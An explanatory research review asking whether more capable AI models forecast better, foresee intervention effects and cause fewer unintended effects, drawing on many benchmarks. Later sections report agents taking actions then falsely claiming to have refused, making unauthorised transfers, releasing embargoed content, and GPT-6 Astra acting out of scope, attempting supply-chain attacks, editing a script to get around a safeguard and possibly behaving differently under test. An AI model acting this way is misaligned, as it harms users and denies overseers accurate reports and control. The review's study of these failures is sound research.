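A model might forecast better if it were told that the numbers were COVID-19 cases and not, say, sales of a new product. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date, the correlation for COVID-19 rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the domain raised the correlation by 0.86 for house prices, making it positive, and by 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the simulated epidemics. It made no difference for hyperinflation.

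Some of this improvement may come from memory. The pandemic and the housing crash are in the models' training data, so a model that recognises either series may recall how it ended. Memory is less likely to explain the results of a second measles test, where a one-sentence hint identified the numbers only as following a communicable disease. With that hint, the correlation went from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks and from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks. A vaguer warning that "the current trend may or may not continue" helped with house prices but not with COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

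Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the hyperinflation result. When asked what had been happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, four models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)", but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high. This is perhaps the paper's most worrying result for the argument about foresight, because the model brought up the relevant knowledge unprompted but didn't use it in the forecast.

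### Reasoning, newer models and earlier inverse scaling

Low reasoning effort is unlikely to be the main reason more capable models forecast worse, though the direct test covered only three models. Outside the game, Merrill and colleagues ran models at their lowest reasoning setting where they could, which might have handicapped the most capable ones. When they reran three of these models on 300 measles series with extended reasoning, scores improved at some middle distances but hardly changed at 16 and 20 weeks, and the correlation changed by less than 0.03. Among the 11 models that reasoned by default in the game, the correlation at turn 270 was −0.56, which was more negative than for the full set but not statistically significant.

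The most capable model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, with an ECI of 155. Developers have since released stronger models, and the history of inverse scaling is a reason not to assume the trend extends to them. Merrill and colleagues recount that in 2023 McKenzie and colleagues found tasks on which larger models did worse because they were more easily distracted or more inclined to flatter the user. Wei and colleagues then showed that performance on many of these tasks was U-shaped, falling as models grew and recovering in still larger ones. The forecasting reversal showed no such recovery up to an ECI of 155, but this is little evidence about models at 165.

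Inverse scaling also occurs outside forecasting. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems, or 7.7%. Models with at most 10 billion parameters answered 66% of those problems correctly, compared with 42% for models with at least 70 billion. The researchers chose these problems because small models did better on them, so chance probably exaggerates the gap.

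No independent group appears to have replicated the forecasting reversal or tested it on models above 155. For autumn 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute planned questions about ranges of values, which could provide such a test on real events.

By contrast, Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Some experts doubt that this pattern is real. If it is, it resembles the outbreak that reached 1,500, where the model with the higher upper percentile does better.

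### Rare, large losses

Most of the harm from catastrophes comes from a few very large events, and a score with a maximum per question can't reflect this. Suppose one model has a Brier score of 0.04 on 99 questions and 1, the worst possible, on the hundredth, while another scores 0.06 on all of them. The first has the better average, 0.0496, whether the hundredth question was about a delayed train or a pandemic. But if it was about a pandemic, someone who relied on the first model could suffer far greater losses. Merrill and colleagues make a similar point about hospitals and investment portfolios, where a single extreme outcome can matter more than the accuracy of the typical forecast.

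Yes-or-no questions can ask about catastrophes directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several leading models estimate the probability of catastrophic events. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about measles even at the highest threshold, which is mildly encouraging for forecasting catastrophes this way. But a tenth of outcomes exceeded that threshold, and catastrophes are much rarer.

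Accuracy on yes-or-no questions is also very hard to check when the events are rare. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% understates the risk tenfold, yet their expected Brier score is only (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081 worse than that of a forecaster who says 1%. An evaluator would need nearly 4,000 independent questions of this kind, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of telling the two forecasters apart.

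The danger of forecasting too much growth depends on what is growing. In an epidemic, it leads to too much caution, which does some harm but is usually better than too little. With house prices or a treasury, the disaster is a break in the growth trend. That outcome lies at the lower end of the forecast, where more capable models did no better in the game.

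## Does general capability predict how well a model foresees the effects of an action?

More capable models probably foresee the effects of an action somewhat better, but the evidence comes from groups of about ten models. Among the eleven models compared in *CivWorldBench*, those with higher general capability scores made smaller errors about the size of an effect, largely because they predicted smaller effects. They were at most slightly better at predicting whether a quantity would rise or fall.

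### Seeing a republic and making one

The earlier example of republics with full treasuries shows how far an observation and an intervention can differ. Suppose half the civilisations in a game are rich and half are poor, and 80% of the rich ones and 20% of the poor ones become republics. By the end, 90% of the rich and 10% of the poor have full treasuries, whatever their government.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 civilisations become republics. Of the 100, 50 are rich, including 40 of the republics. A rich civilisation has a 90% chance of a full treasury, and any other has a 10% chance. A forecaster who knows only that a civilisation became a republic should give it a 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% chance of a full treasury. If a player instead picks a civilisation at random and turns it into a republic, the switch doesn't make it rich, so its chance stays at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50%.

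If *z* stands for the background condition, here rich or poor, the general formulas are

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, *z*) P(*z* | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, *z*) P(*z*),

where each sum runs over the values of *z*. The second formula holds if *z* includes everything that influences both X and Y. The formulas differ only in the last term, because observing X is evidence about *z*, while bringing X about leaves *z* as it was. A model that confused the two would expect a new republic to gain 24 percentage points from a change that does nothing.

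Open-ended side effects have no answer key, since nobody can list everything that a real action changed, so most tests use simulated worlds.

### Two small pilots

In two pilots, Lee and colleagues tested nine models on their Freeciv interventions, the switch to a republic and the extra 500 gold. They compared two forecasts from each model, one made with knowledge of the change and one without, to what happened in the altered game. The intervention gain is how much closer the informed forecast was to the actual outcome.

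All nine models had positive gains in both pilots, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. A positive gain is easy to achieve, since a model told about 500 extra gold can improve its treasury forecast just by adding 500. A model whose uninformed forecast was poor also has more room to improve, so a larger gain doesn't necessarily mean a better understanding of the effect.

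Lee and colleagues also checked whether the wording alone changes a forecast, using Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine models. With a placebo condition that changed nothing, its Brier score was 0.165, almost the same as the 0.169 it got with no condition. With the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, worse than always answering 50%. They take this as evidence that the model responds to the content of the intervention and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but it is strange that its forecasts became so much worse when those of the nine other models all improved. This check may have scored the forecasts against the original game, which could explain the difference.

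The paper reports correlations with the ECI only for ordinary yes-or-no forecasts, not for these gains. Lee and colleagues describe the pilots as demonstrations, not as a fully powered benchmark.

### How CivWorldBench measures foresight

*CivWorldBench* uses the same game on a much larger scale, with 475 games and 1,900 points at which models make predictions. At each point, a model reads a summary of events and three snapshots of the game taken 20 or 40 turns apart. It then forecasts quantities and events, infers hidden facts such as which civilisation is the most aggressive, and predicts what would happen if someone altered the game.

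The eleven kinds of alteration include extra gold, the loss of cities, a new technology and a change to a civilisation's personality. The researchers run four copies of each saved game. Two continue unaltered, one gets the real alteration, and one gets a placebo, a similar change that should matter much less. If the real alteration destroys large cities, for example, the placebo destroys the same number of small ones.

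The true effect *d* on a quantity is the quantity's value in the altered game minus its value in an unaltered one. The predicted effect *d̂* is the model's median forecast of the quantity with the alteration minus its median forecast without it. Three measures use *d* and *d̂*.

Direction is the share of predicted effects with the right sign, so guessing gives 50%. Capture grades their size:

Capture = 1 − Σ|*d̂* − *d*| / Σ|*d*|.

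If destroying a city lowers the population by 10 units, a prediction of −12 scores 0.8, a prediction of no effect scores 0, and a prediction of −25 scores −0.5 despite having the right sign. Any prediction more than twice as large as the true effect scores lower than a prediction of no effect.

The last measure, specificity, is 1 minus the ratio of the model's average predicted effect for placebos to its average for real alterations, ignoring signs. It is 1 if the model predicts effects only for real alterations and 0 if it predicts equally large effects for both.

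### Who forecasts well and who foresees effects

The table gives results for the setting in which models receive the whole map. General capability here is the score on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, not the ECI. A quantity score of 0 means a model did as well as a simple extrapolation of recent trends, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the average size of the predicted effects on a common scale, with the figure for placebos in brackets.

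| Model | General index | Quantity | Capture | Direction | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 45 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 65% | 0.07 (0.06) |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | 0.37 | −0.25 | 57% | 0.13 (0.12) |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | 0.34 | −0.35 | 61% | 0.18 (0.16) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40 | 0.19 | −0.58 | 64% | 0.26 (0.24) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 40 | 0.26 | −0.57 | 60% | 0.25 (0.23) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 0.27 | −0.60 | 63% | 0.17 (0.17) |
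| Qwen3.8-27B | 34 | 0.25 | −0.34 | 61% | 0.20 (0.20) |
| Inkling | 26 | 0.22 | −0.31 | 54% | 0.15 (0.15) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 23 | 0.08 | −0.63 | 43% | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 64% | 0.38 (0.30) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 | 0.03 | −0.65 | 57% | 0.56 (0.50) |

Every model here did worse on Capture than a guess of no effect. The researchers repeated the test in two other settings, one where models are given only what a single civilisation knows and another with different game rules. Only one of the 33 Capture scores was positive, at +0.01 for Claude Opus 5 in the single-civilisation setting. Chance events in the games don't explain the negative scores, because a guess of no effect gets 0 however noisy the games are. The models overestimate effects even when they have the direction right, and between 17% and 35% of those predictions, depending on the model, were more than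 twice the true effect.

Models that were better at forecasting quantities also tended to make smaller errors about effects, but they were only slightly better at getting the direction right. Across all eleven models, the rank correlation between quantity forecasts and Capture is about 0.75, while the correlation between quantity forecasts and direction is only about 0.27. GLM-5.3 was the best forecaster of quantities and came second on Capture, but eighth on direction. Gemma 4 31B came eighth on quantities and second on direction.

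The reversals on direction are smaller than they look. The benchmark counts a missing or unreadable answer as wrong. GLM-5.3 failed to answer 8% of the time, and Nemotron 3 Ultra failed roughly a third of the time, which is why Nemotron appears to do worse than guessing. When they did predict an effect, GLM-5.3 had the right sign 63% of the time and Nemotron 64%. Nine of the eleven models were between 61% and 64%, so small differences decide most of the ranking.

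Chance also limits how well any model could do, because it partly determines how an altered game drifts from the original. The researchers estimate that even someone who knew the true mechanism would get the direction right only about 71% of the time.

### Does general capability help?

The researchers report rank correlations between the general index and each of their measures:

| Measure | Whole map | Different rules | One civilisation's view |
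|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity forecasts | +0.84 | +0.92 | +0.67 |
| Event forecasts | +0.75 | +0.77 | +0.86 |
| Hidden traits | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Hidden rules | +0.15 | +0.23 | +0.31 |
| Capture | +0.76 | +0.58 | +0.75 |
| Direction | +0.34 | +0.34 | +0.39 |
| Specificity | +0.15 | +0.65 | +0.55 |

The correlation of 0.76 between capability and Capture is as high as those for ordinary forecasts, but it may overstate how much foresight rises with capability. A model can raise its Capture score just by predicting smaller effects, because its score then moves closer to the 0 that a guess of no effect would earn. In the whole-map results, the rank correlation between Capture and how small a model's predicted effects are is 0.89. More capable models predict smaller effects, and after accounting for the size of predicted effects, the correlation between capability and Capture falls to about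 0.3.

Predicting smaller effects is an improvement for models that overreact, and it may come from having learned that most changes to a large game fade away. But Claude Opus 5, which had the best Capture score, reacted almost as strongly to placebos (0.06) as to real alterations (0.07). It seems to have predicted smaller effects in general, without being much better at identifying which alterations mattered.

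Knowledge of the particular game made a bigger difference than the gaps between models. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a manual on the game's rules and the behaviour of its computer players, patterns from 447 other games, and tools for calculation. Its Capture rose from −0.60 to +0.13, its direction accuracy from 63% to 76%, and its specificity from −0.02 to 0.86, all better than any unassisted model, although its general capability had not changed. The test doesn't separate the effect of the manual from the effects of the tools and the extra reasoning, but it suggests that a capable model in an unfamiliar setting can miss effects that it would foresee with a good description of how the setting works.

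In another test, models wrote a small program to simulate the game before answering. This raised Sol's Capture from −0.53 to −0.24, though on only 30 decision points. It lowered the scores of four other models, including Kimi K3, which has a higher general index than Sol.

The researchers also had models advise an agent that was playing the game. Advice from Sol and Opus 5 raised the agent's score by 1.4 and 1.3 points compared with letting it review its own plan, while advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.7. None of these changes is distinguishable from zero on its own, but the gap between Opus 5 and Kimi is. Kimi was the best of the three at forecasting quantities and the worst at predicting the direction of effects.

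*CivWorldBench* also combines all its tasks into one index, which the researchers say tracks an ability specific to forecasting. The index correlates at 0.79 to 0.95 with four rankings of real-world forecasters and at 0.76 with general capability, but these figures come from different sets of models. In comparisons on the same models, general capability predicted three of the four rankings better than the index did, and the fourth comparison had only three models.

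### What ten models can show

Only one of these results, from *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), uses the ECI. Ten models' scores for predicting the results of six experiments had a moderate correlation with the index (0.51), which became very strong (0.86) when GPT-6 Astra was excluded.

The standard way to calculate a margin of error for a correlation *r* across *n* models is Fisher's transformation,

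*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

which turns *r* into a number whose errors roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 3). Suppose that nine models give a correlation of 0.5. Then *z* is 0.549, and the 95% interval extends 1.96/√6 = 0.800 on either side, from −0.251 to 1.349. Converting back gives correlations from about −0.25 to 0.87. The true relation could be slightly negative, or it could be nearly as strong as any between two benchmarks.

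A correlation of 0.5 needs at least 16 models for its confidence interval to exclude zero. With 53 models, the interval would run from 0.27 to 0.68. *Frontier Lag* compares the ECI with Chatbot Arena ratings across 53 models, and the interval for that correlation is narrower, from 0.889 to 0.962, partly because very high correlations have smaller errors.

For the eleven models in the Freeciv test, the interval for the correlation with capability is about 0.29 to 0.93 for Capture and −0.33 to 0.78 for direction. Capability is probably related to Capture, but these results don't establish whether that relationship is stronger than the one with direction. The formula used gives intervals that are slightly too narrow for rank correlations, and it treats models from the same developer as independent.

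*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) has a similar problem. Its test, AutumnBench, measures how well models learn how an environment works by interacting with it. Scores have a rank correlation of 0.89 with SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and 0.26 with AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The researchers suggest that software work, like their test, requires learning how a system behaves. That is plausible, but the correlations and the reported p-value suggest that only about six models were compared. With six models, the 95% confidence intervals would be 0.28 to 0.99 for SWE-bench Verified and −0.70 to 0.88 for AIME 2025.

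### Real experiments

Researchers have tested some real-world interventions in experiments, so predictions about their effects can be checked against the results. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, built an automated system that predicted the results of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. It performed worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Since the experiments were already in the literature, a model's training data may have included some of the results.

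*SciPredict* (2026) reduces this risk by using natural-science experiments from papers published after March 2025 and switching off web search. Some models were slightly more accurate than human experts, but the models were poor at judging which of their own predictions to trust. This matters for an agent that has to decide whether to act or ask someone first.

A model can simulate people's responses realistically and still misjudge how a treatment changes them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) used three models to simulate the responses of 59,508 participants in an experiment across 62 countries. The realism of the simulated responses was only weakly correlated with how accurately they reproduced the treatment's effect, and choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic responses could make the estimated effects less accurate.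 Two further experiments with 20,785 participants showed the same pattern. The gap between realism and accuracy was larger for behaviour than for attitudes, apparently because the models inferred changes in behaviour from patterns in attitudes.

Three models are too few to show whether greater capability closes this gap. Their results, which don't come from a game, are still a reason not to substitute a model's forecasting record for a test of how well it predicts the effects of interventions.

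### When the model knows the rules

Strong models do much better than weak ones when the prompt states exactly what every action does. In *LLM-BabyBench*, Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025) describe a small grid world in text and ask models where an agent will be after a list of moves. Kimi-K2.5 was right 98% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 92%, compared with 55% for Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of seven models.

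The differences between models grow with the number of moves. For lists of one to three moves, every model was at least 94% accurate. For lists of 26 or more, accuracy ranged from 93% for Kimi-K2.5 to 5% for Llama 4 Scout, with GPT-5.4 at 47%. Small errors compound over a long list, so a model that is right about each move 97% of the time, with independent errors, would be right about all 26 only 45% of the time.

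Tracking a position is easier than working out causes from a description. *METER* (2026) tests whether models can use a given text to answer questions about associations, interventions and what would have happened otherwise. It finds marked weaknesses and concludes that models need targeted training for this. If so, gains in general capability alone may not be enough.

*World Agent* (2026), which tests whether models can keep a simulated world running, also found uneven skills. GLM 5.3 Flash matched a DeepSeek model when it had to commit to its predictions in advance, but scored lowest of four models on counterfactual questions, at 0.32. Kimi K3 scored highest, at 0.59, though from a single round of testing. The researchers concluded that running a world is not one skill that improves with general model quality. Every model scored below 0.25 on looking ahead, and none could reliably predict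 the state of the simulated world 48 time units later.

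## Do more capable agents cause fewer unintended effects?

More capable agents do not reliably cause fewer unintended effects. In a test of eleven models on office work, the agents that completed the most tasks caused about as much collateral damage as the others. Changing the agents' instructions could affect the damage more than changing the model. Agents also make poor use of predictions, even exact ones from a simulator.

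### From foresight to restraint

Foresight prevents harm only if the agent uses it before acting and then changes its plan. Let *f* be the chance that an agent would predict a harm if it considered the question, *c* the chance that it considers the question before acting, and *h* the chance that it then holds back. The chance that foresight prevents the harm is

*f* × *c* × *h*.

The agent from the first section might delete the only copy of the payroll records. Suppose it thinks about the consequences before half of its deletions, recognises the danger 90% of the time when it does, and holds back in 80% of the cases where it recognises the danger. It then avoids 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 36% of such losses. If it recognised the danger every time it thought ahead, this would rise only to 40%. If it instead thought ahead before 90% of its deletions, it would avoid about 65%.

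Tests of how accurately a model predicts effects measure something close to *f*, while the amount of collateral damage depends on all three. If two agents always think ahead, one that foresees 90% of harms and holds back from half of those avoids 45% of harms, the same share as one that foresees half and holds back from 90% of those. An agent can also avoid harm without any foresight, by asking permission before it does anything.

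### Collateral damage in office work

SABENCH, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of changes the user has authorised, and a program counts any other change as collateral damage, except marking a message as read while dealing with it.

Every task contains a trap. The request may be ambiguous, as when the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email and Alice has sent two with that subject. Every agent is instructed to ask a question in such cases instead of guessing. Other tasks include a lookalike of the right email, or a change that affects other people, as when moving a meeting sends new invitations to outside partners. Others include a tempting extra job, such as updating a ticket linked to the email the agent has to answer.

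Agents caused collateral damage in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous tasks and 8.4% on the rest. People outside the simulated workplace could see the effects in about half of the damaging runs. Damage was more likely when the target was connected to other items. The rate was 9% when the target had no connected items, 22% when it belonged to something larger, such as a series of meetings, and 21% when related items were in another tool.

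The table gives percentages for each model. The figures for clear tasks follow from the paper's other results.

| Model | Task success | Damage, all tasks | Damage, clear tasks | Damage, ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 26.7 |
| GLM-5 | 89.0 | 11.9 | 7.1 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0 | 12.4 | 5.1 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 40.0 |
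| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 13.4 | 8.3 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5 | 17.4 | 12.8 | 33.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.6 | 18.4 | 12.8 | 37.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0 | 18.9 | 10.3 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6 | 23.9 | 12.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5 | 25.9 | 16.0 | 60.0 |

The highest damage rate among the models is 4.7 times the lowest, although they all completed between 86% and 96% of tasks. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 differ by half a percentage point in task success but by 16 percentage points in damage rate.

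Across eleven models, the rank correlation between success and avoiding damage is −0.15 (95% interval about −0.69 to 0.49). On clear tasks alone, it is −0.02. So there is no sign that more successful agents do less damage, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate relation in either direction.

Task success is also a poor measure of capability here, because asking questions lowers it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the least damage and tied for the lowest success rate. It failed 29 of the 156 clear tasks, but in 27 of those it changed nothing and ended with an unnecessary question, so it may have been able to do most of the tasks it failed.

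The paper does not report how damage correlates with an independent measure of capability such as the ECI, but comparing models from the same company is a rough substitute. GPT-5.4 did less than half as much damage as GPT-5.4-mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did less than half as much as Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly more damage than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Two of the three pairs therefore suggest that more capable models do less damage, a pattern that the correlation between damage and task success would hide.

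The paper's headline figure, that 12.8% of successful runs also caused damage, includes runs on ambiguous tasks. These tasks have no goal to meet, so the benchmark counts every run on them as a success. They account for 192 of the 252 successful runs with damage. On clear tasks, agents caused damage in 4.1% of successful runs.

Collateral damage in this sense need not be harmful. In one task, a client complains about a software fault and the user asks for a reply. Four of the eleven models sent the reply and added a comment to the linked internal ticket. An agent could foresee exactly what that comment would do and think it helpful. Three human annotators reviewed 106 changes. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. They reached no clear majority on the other 28, so whether a change falls within a request is often a matter of opinion.

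### Changing the instructions

An experiment in the same paper helps separate ability from willingness. On 115 of the riskier tasks, the researchers told three models to stop and ask before sending anything outside the workplace or changing anything the user had not named. This cut GPT-5.4's damage rate from 18.3% to 5.2%, Kimi K2.5's from 25.2% to 12.2%, and Qwen 3.5 Plus's from 24.3% to 7.0%. Qwen's damage rate with the instruction was less than half of GPT-5.4's rate without it.

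The models' underlying abilities stayed the same, so the instruction must have changed how they used them. It also lowered task success by 13 to 17 points, so some of the improvement came from general caution, which doesn't require foreseeing what a particular action will do.

The researchers also tried instructing the models to list all the changes they intended to make before making any. This comes closer to having an agent use its own foresight, but it helped less. Damage fell by 5 points for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which could be chance, and by 11 points for Qwen. Task success fell by only 2 to 7 points. The researchers didn't test an instruction to predict the consequences of each change, which listing the changes doesn't require.

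### Knowing when to stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should not act. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail that makes it wrong or unsafe to complete, such as a missing tool or contradictory records, and the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair.

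Across 17 models, agents correctly went ahead 81% of the time and correctly held back 59% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

Liu and colleagues found that in 115 of the runs where the agent should have held back (2.6%), it took the action and then claimed to have refused. On tasks that involve changing something, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in roughly one in ten of the runs where they should have held back. A user who believes the claim won't know there is anything to undo. In a related failure, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

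Missing information doesn't explain most of these failures. On tasks where the warning sign appears only after the agent starts work, the agent had already received it in 74% of failures, though this doesn't prove that the agent understood it. Some runs give clearer evidence. GPT-5.4 repeated a label reading "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content anyway. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing, then made unauthorised transfers of $500.

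Agents were also no more careful when their actions had consequences. They refused in 63% of the tasks that involved changing something and 62% of those that asked only for information. An agent that weighed the effects of a mistake would presumably refuse more often when the task involved changing something.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to hold back is largely independent of the ability to do tasks. Their main evidence is that, within each model, success on the ordinary version of a scenario has an average correlation of −0.10 with success on the altered version. But we can't tell from this figure whether more capable models are better at holding back. If a scenario makes a model likely to act, the model will tend to pass the ordinary version and fail the altered one, which lowers the correlation even if more capable models do better on both.

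Comparisons between models are more relevant, and their results are mixed. Among pairs where the model handled the ordinary version correctly, Claude Haiku 4.5 also held back correctly in 62%, Sonnet 4.6 in 65% and Opus 4.7 in 78%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 66% and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash in 43%. But GPT-5.5 did so in 60%, below the 67% of the much older GPT-5, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 42%, below its predecessor's 50%. Some companies' newer models got better at holding back, while other companies' newer models got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

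Restraint may still be a fairly stable trait of each model. Eight models have results on both this test and SABENCH, and those that held back more often in one tended to do less damage in the other. The rank correlation was 0.65, but with so few models, the 95% interval just includes zero.

### Agents with a simulator

If poor predictions were the main problem, giving an agent accurate ones should help. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models access to a simulator while the models played two puzzle games, navigated rooms and controlled a robot arm. Before making any move, a model could try it in the simulator, which predicted the result exactly because it ran the move in a copy of the current situation.

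GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of tasks and the smallest Qwen model in 7%, while Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost all of them. OpenAI's larger models used it less than its smaller ones, which Qian and colleagues attribute to the larger models' greater confidence in their own reasoning. Across all nine models, however, frequency of use correlated only weakly with performance without the simulator (rank correlation 0.22).

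Access to the simulator lowered average success for six of the nine models, by 4 to 8 points. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini gained 1 or 2 points, and one model didn't change. Forcing agents to simulate before every move lowered success further. The agents often repeated the same simulated actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. Agents that called the simulator more often also failed more often, perhaps because they called it most on hard tasks.

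These tasks measured success at puzzles and did not count unintended effects, and the most capable model was GPT-5. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used newer models and measured safety directly. They tested four agents on office work and simulated household chores. A language model, by default the same one that ran the agent, forecast the risks of each proposed action.

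When agents could choose whether to consult the predictions, they did so in 25% to 47% of the office tasks. They then changed their planned action about nine times out of ten, but the change improved safety in at most a fifth of cases. GPT-5.6 Terra never consulted the predictions during household tasks.

A compulsory check worked better. It blocked actions with a predicted risk until the agent revised them. In office work, it raised all four agents' safety scores by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, though three of them completed less of their work. In household tasks, only one of the four agents finished a larger share of jobs with confirmed safety. The checks also required about six times as much computation in office work, measured by the amount of text the models processed.

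Inaccurate predictions account for some unintended effects. Zhao and colleagues compared seven models' forecasts with recorded outcomes and found that the forecasts often missed risky actions even when their overall accuracy was high. This can happen because most actions are safe. If 10% of actions are risky, a model that predicts every action is safe will be right 90% of the time but identify none of the risky actions. Several models also identified fewer risks when they had to predict further ahead.

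The researchers then changed the predictions given to one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, to see how much their content mattered. The table shows the agent's scores in office work.

| Predictions given to the agent | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| A model's forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Forecasts reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from a test copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

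Irrelevant text gave a higher safety score than real forecasts, so much of the protection must come from interrupting or blocking the agent. With reversed forecasts, the agent finished little of its work and had few chances to break a rule. Zhao and colleagues take such results as evidence that agents don't use the content of predictions faithfully. The content does seem to matter, though, because real forecasts kept the agent almost as safe as irrelevant text and let it finish considerably more of its work.

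For the last row, the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. The agent was no safer with these verified results than with the model's own forecasts, and it still committed violations later in the task. But each result covered only one step, and an agent may need to know where a series of individually harmless steps is leading. The test is therefore weak evidence about what accurate long-range foresight would achieve.

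### Do safety scores follow general capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability, and warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. This suggests that whether more capable agents score better on unintended effects depends on the benchmark. Scores on a test of whether a model knows that an action is dangerous will probably rise with capability, because knowledge does, but whether an agent takes the action also depends on its training and instructions.

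*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve newer models on four benchmarks. One measures how far agents carry out harmful requests, two measure whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in their data, and one measures whether they break rules to meet a target. None counts accidental side effects in ordinary work, and the study doesn't correlate the scores with general capability. The comparison is still indirect evidence, because if scores on all four benchmarks closely followed one general factor, they would rank the models in a similar order.

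The four rankings of the eleven models with complete results did not agree. Their Kendall's *W* was 0.10. Identical rankings would give 1, and four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average.

One of the four sets of scores looks wrong, though. On AgentDojo, which tests resistance to hidden instructions, the paper reports that attacks succeeded essentially every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 40% of the time against Grok 4.20. Yet the first three resisted all 50 attacks on the other test of hidden instructions, and Grok did badly on the two remaining benchmarks. Li and colleagues argue that highly capable agents follow every instruction, including malicious ones. They also note that the rankings agree across AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but the rankings would agree equally well if the scale were reversed.

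Reversing the AgentDojo column would change the conclusion. With an adjustment for ties, *W* is about 0.19 for the published scores and about 0.56 with AgentDojo reversed, a value that chance would rarely produce. Until someone checks the AgentDojo scores, the study is poor evidence that safety benchmarks disagree. Even a *W* of 0.56 would allow large differences between benchmarks. The other test of hidden instructions adds little information, since ten of the eleven models had a perfect score on it.

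The study also surveys 40 agent-safety benchmarks. On one of them, more capable agents misbehaved more on average. Weak agents can also look safe because they fail to complete the harmful action. Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the safety of agents that are equally useful on ordinary tasks. They also report that, on several independent benchmarks, some agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway.

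According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the UK AI Security Institute found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra took unrequested, out-of-scope actions in simulation more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show that Astra lacks foresight, because an agent has to predict what its steps will achieve in order to attack something outside its task. Astra may have predicted the effects of its actions well while pursuing the wrong plan.

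OpenAI, which makes both models, reports the opposite ranking in its own tests and says Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the figures from a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Some of Astra's flagged actions look deliberate, such as editing a deployment script to get around a safeguard. OpenAI acknowledges that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which could make Astra look safer than it would be in real use.

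## Can a dangerous skill arrive before foresight if both follow one factor?

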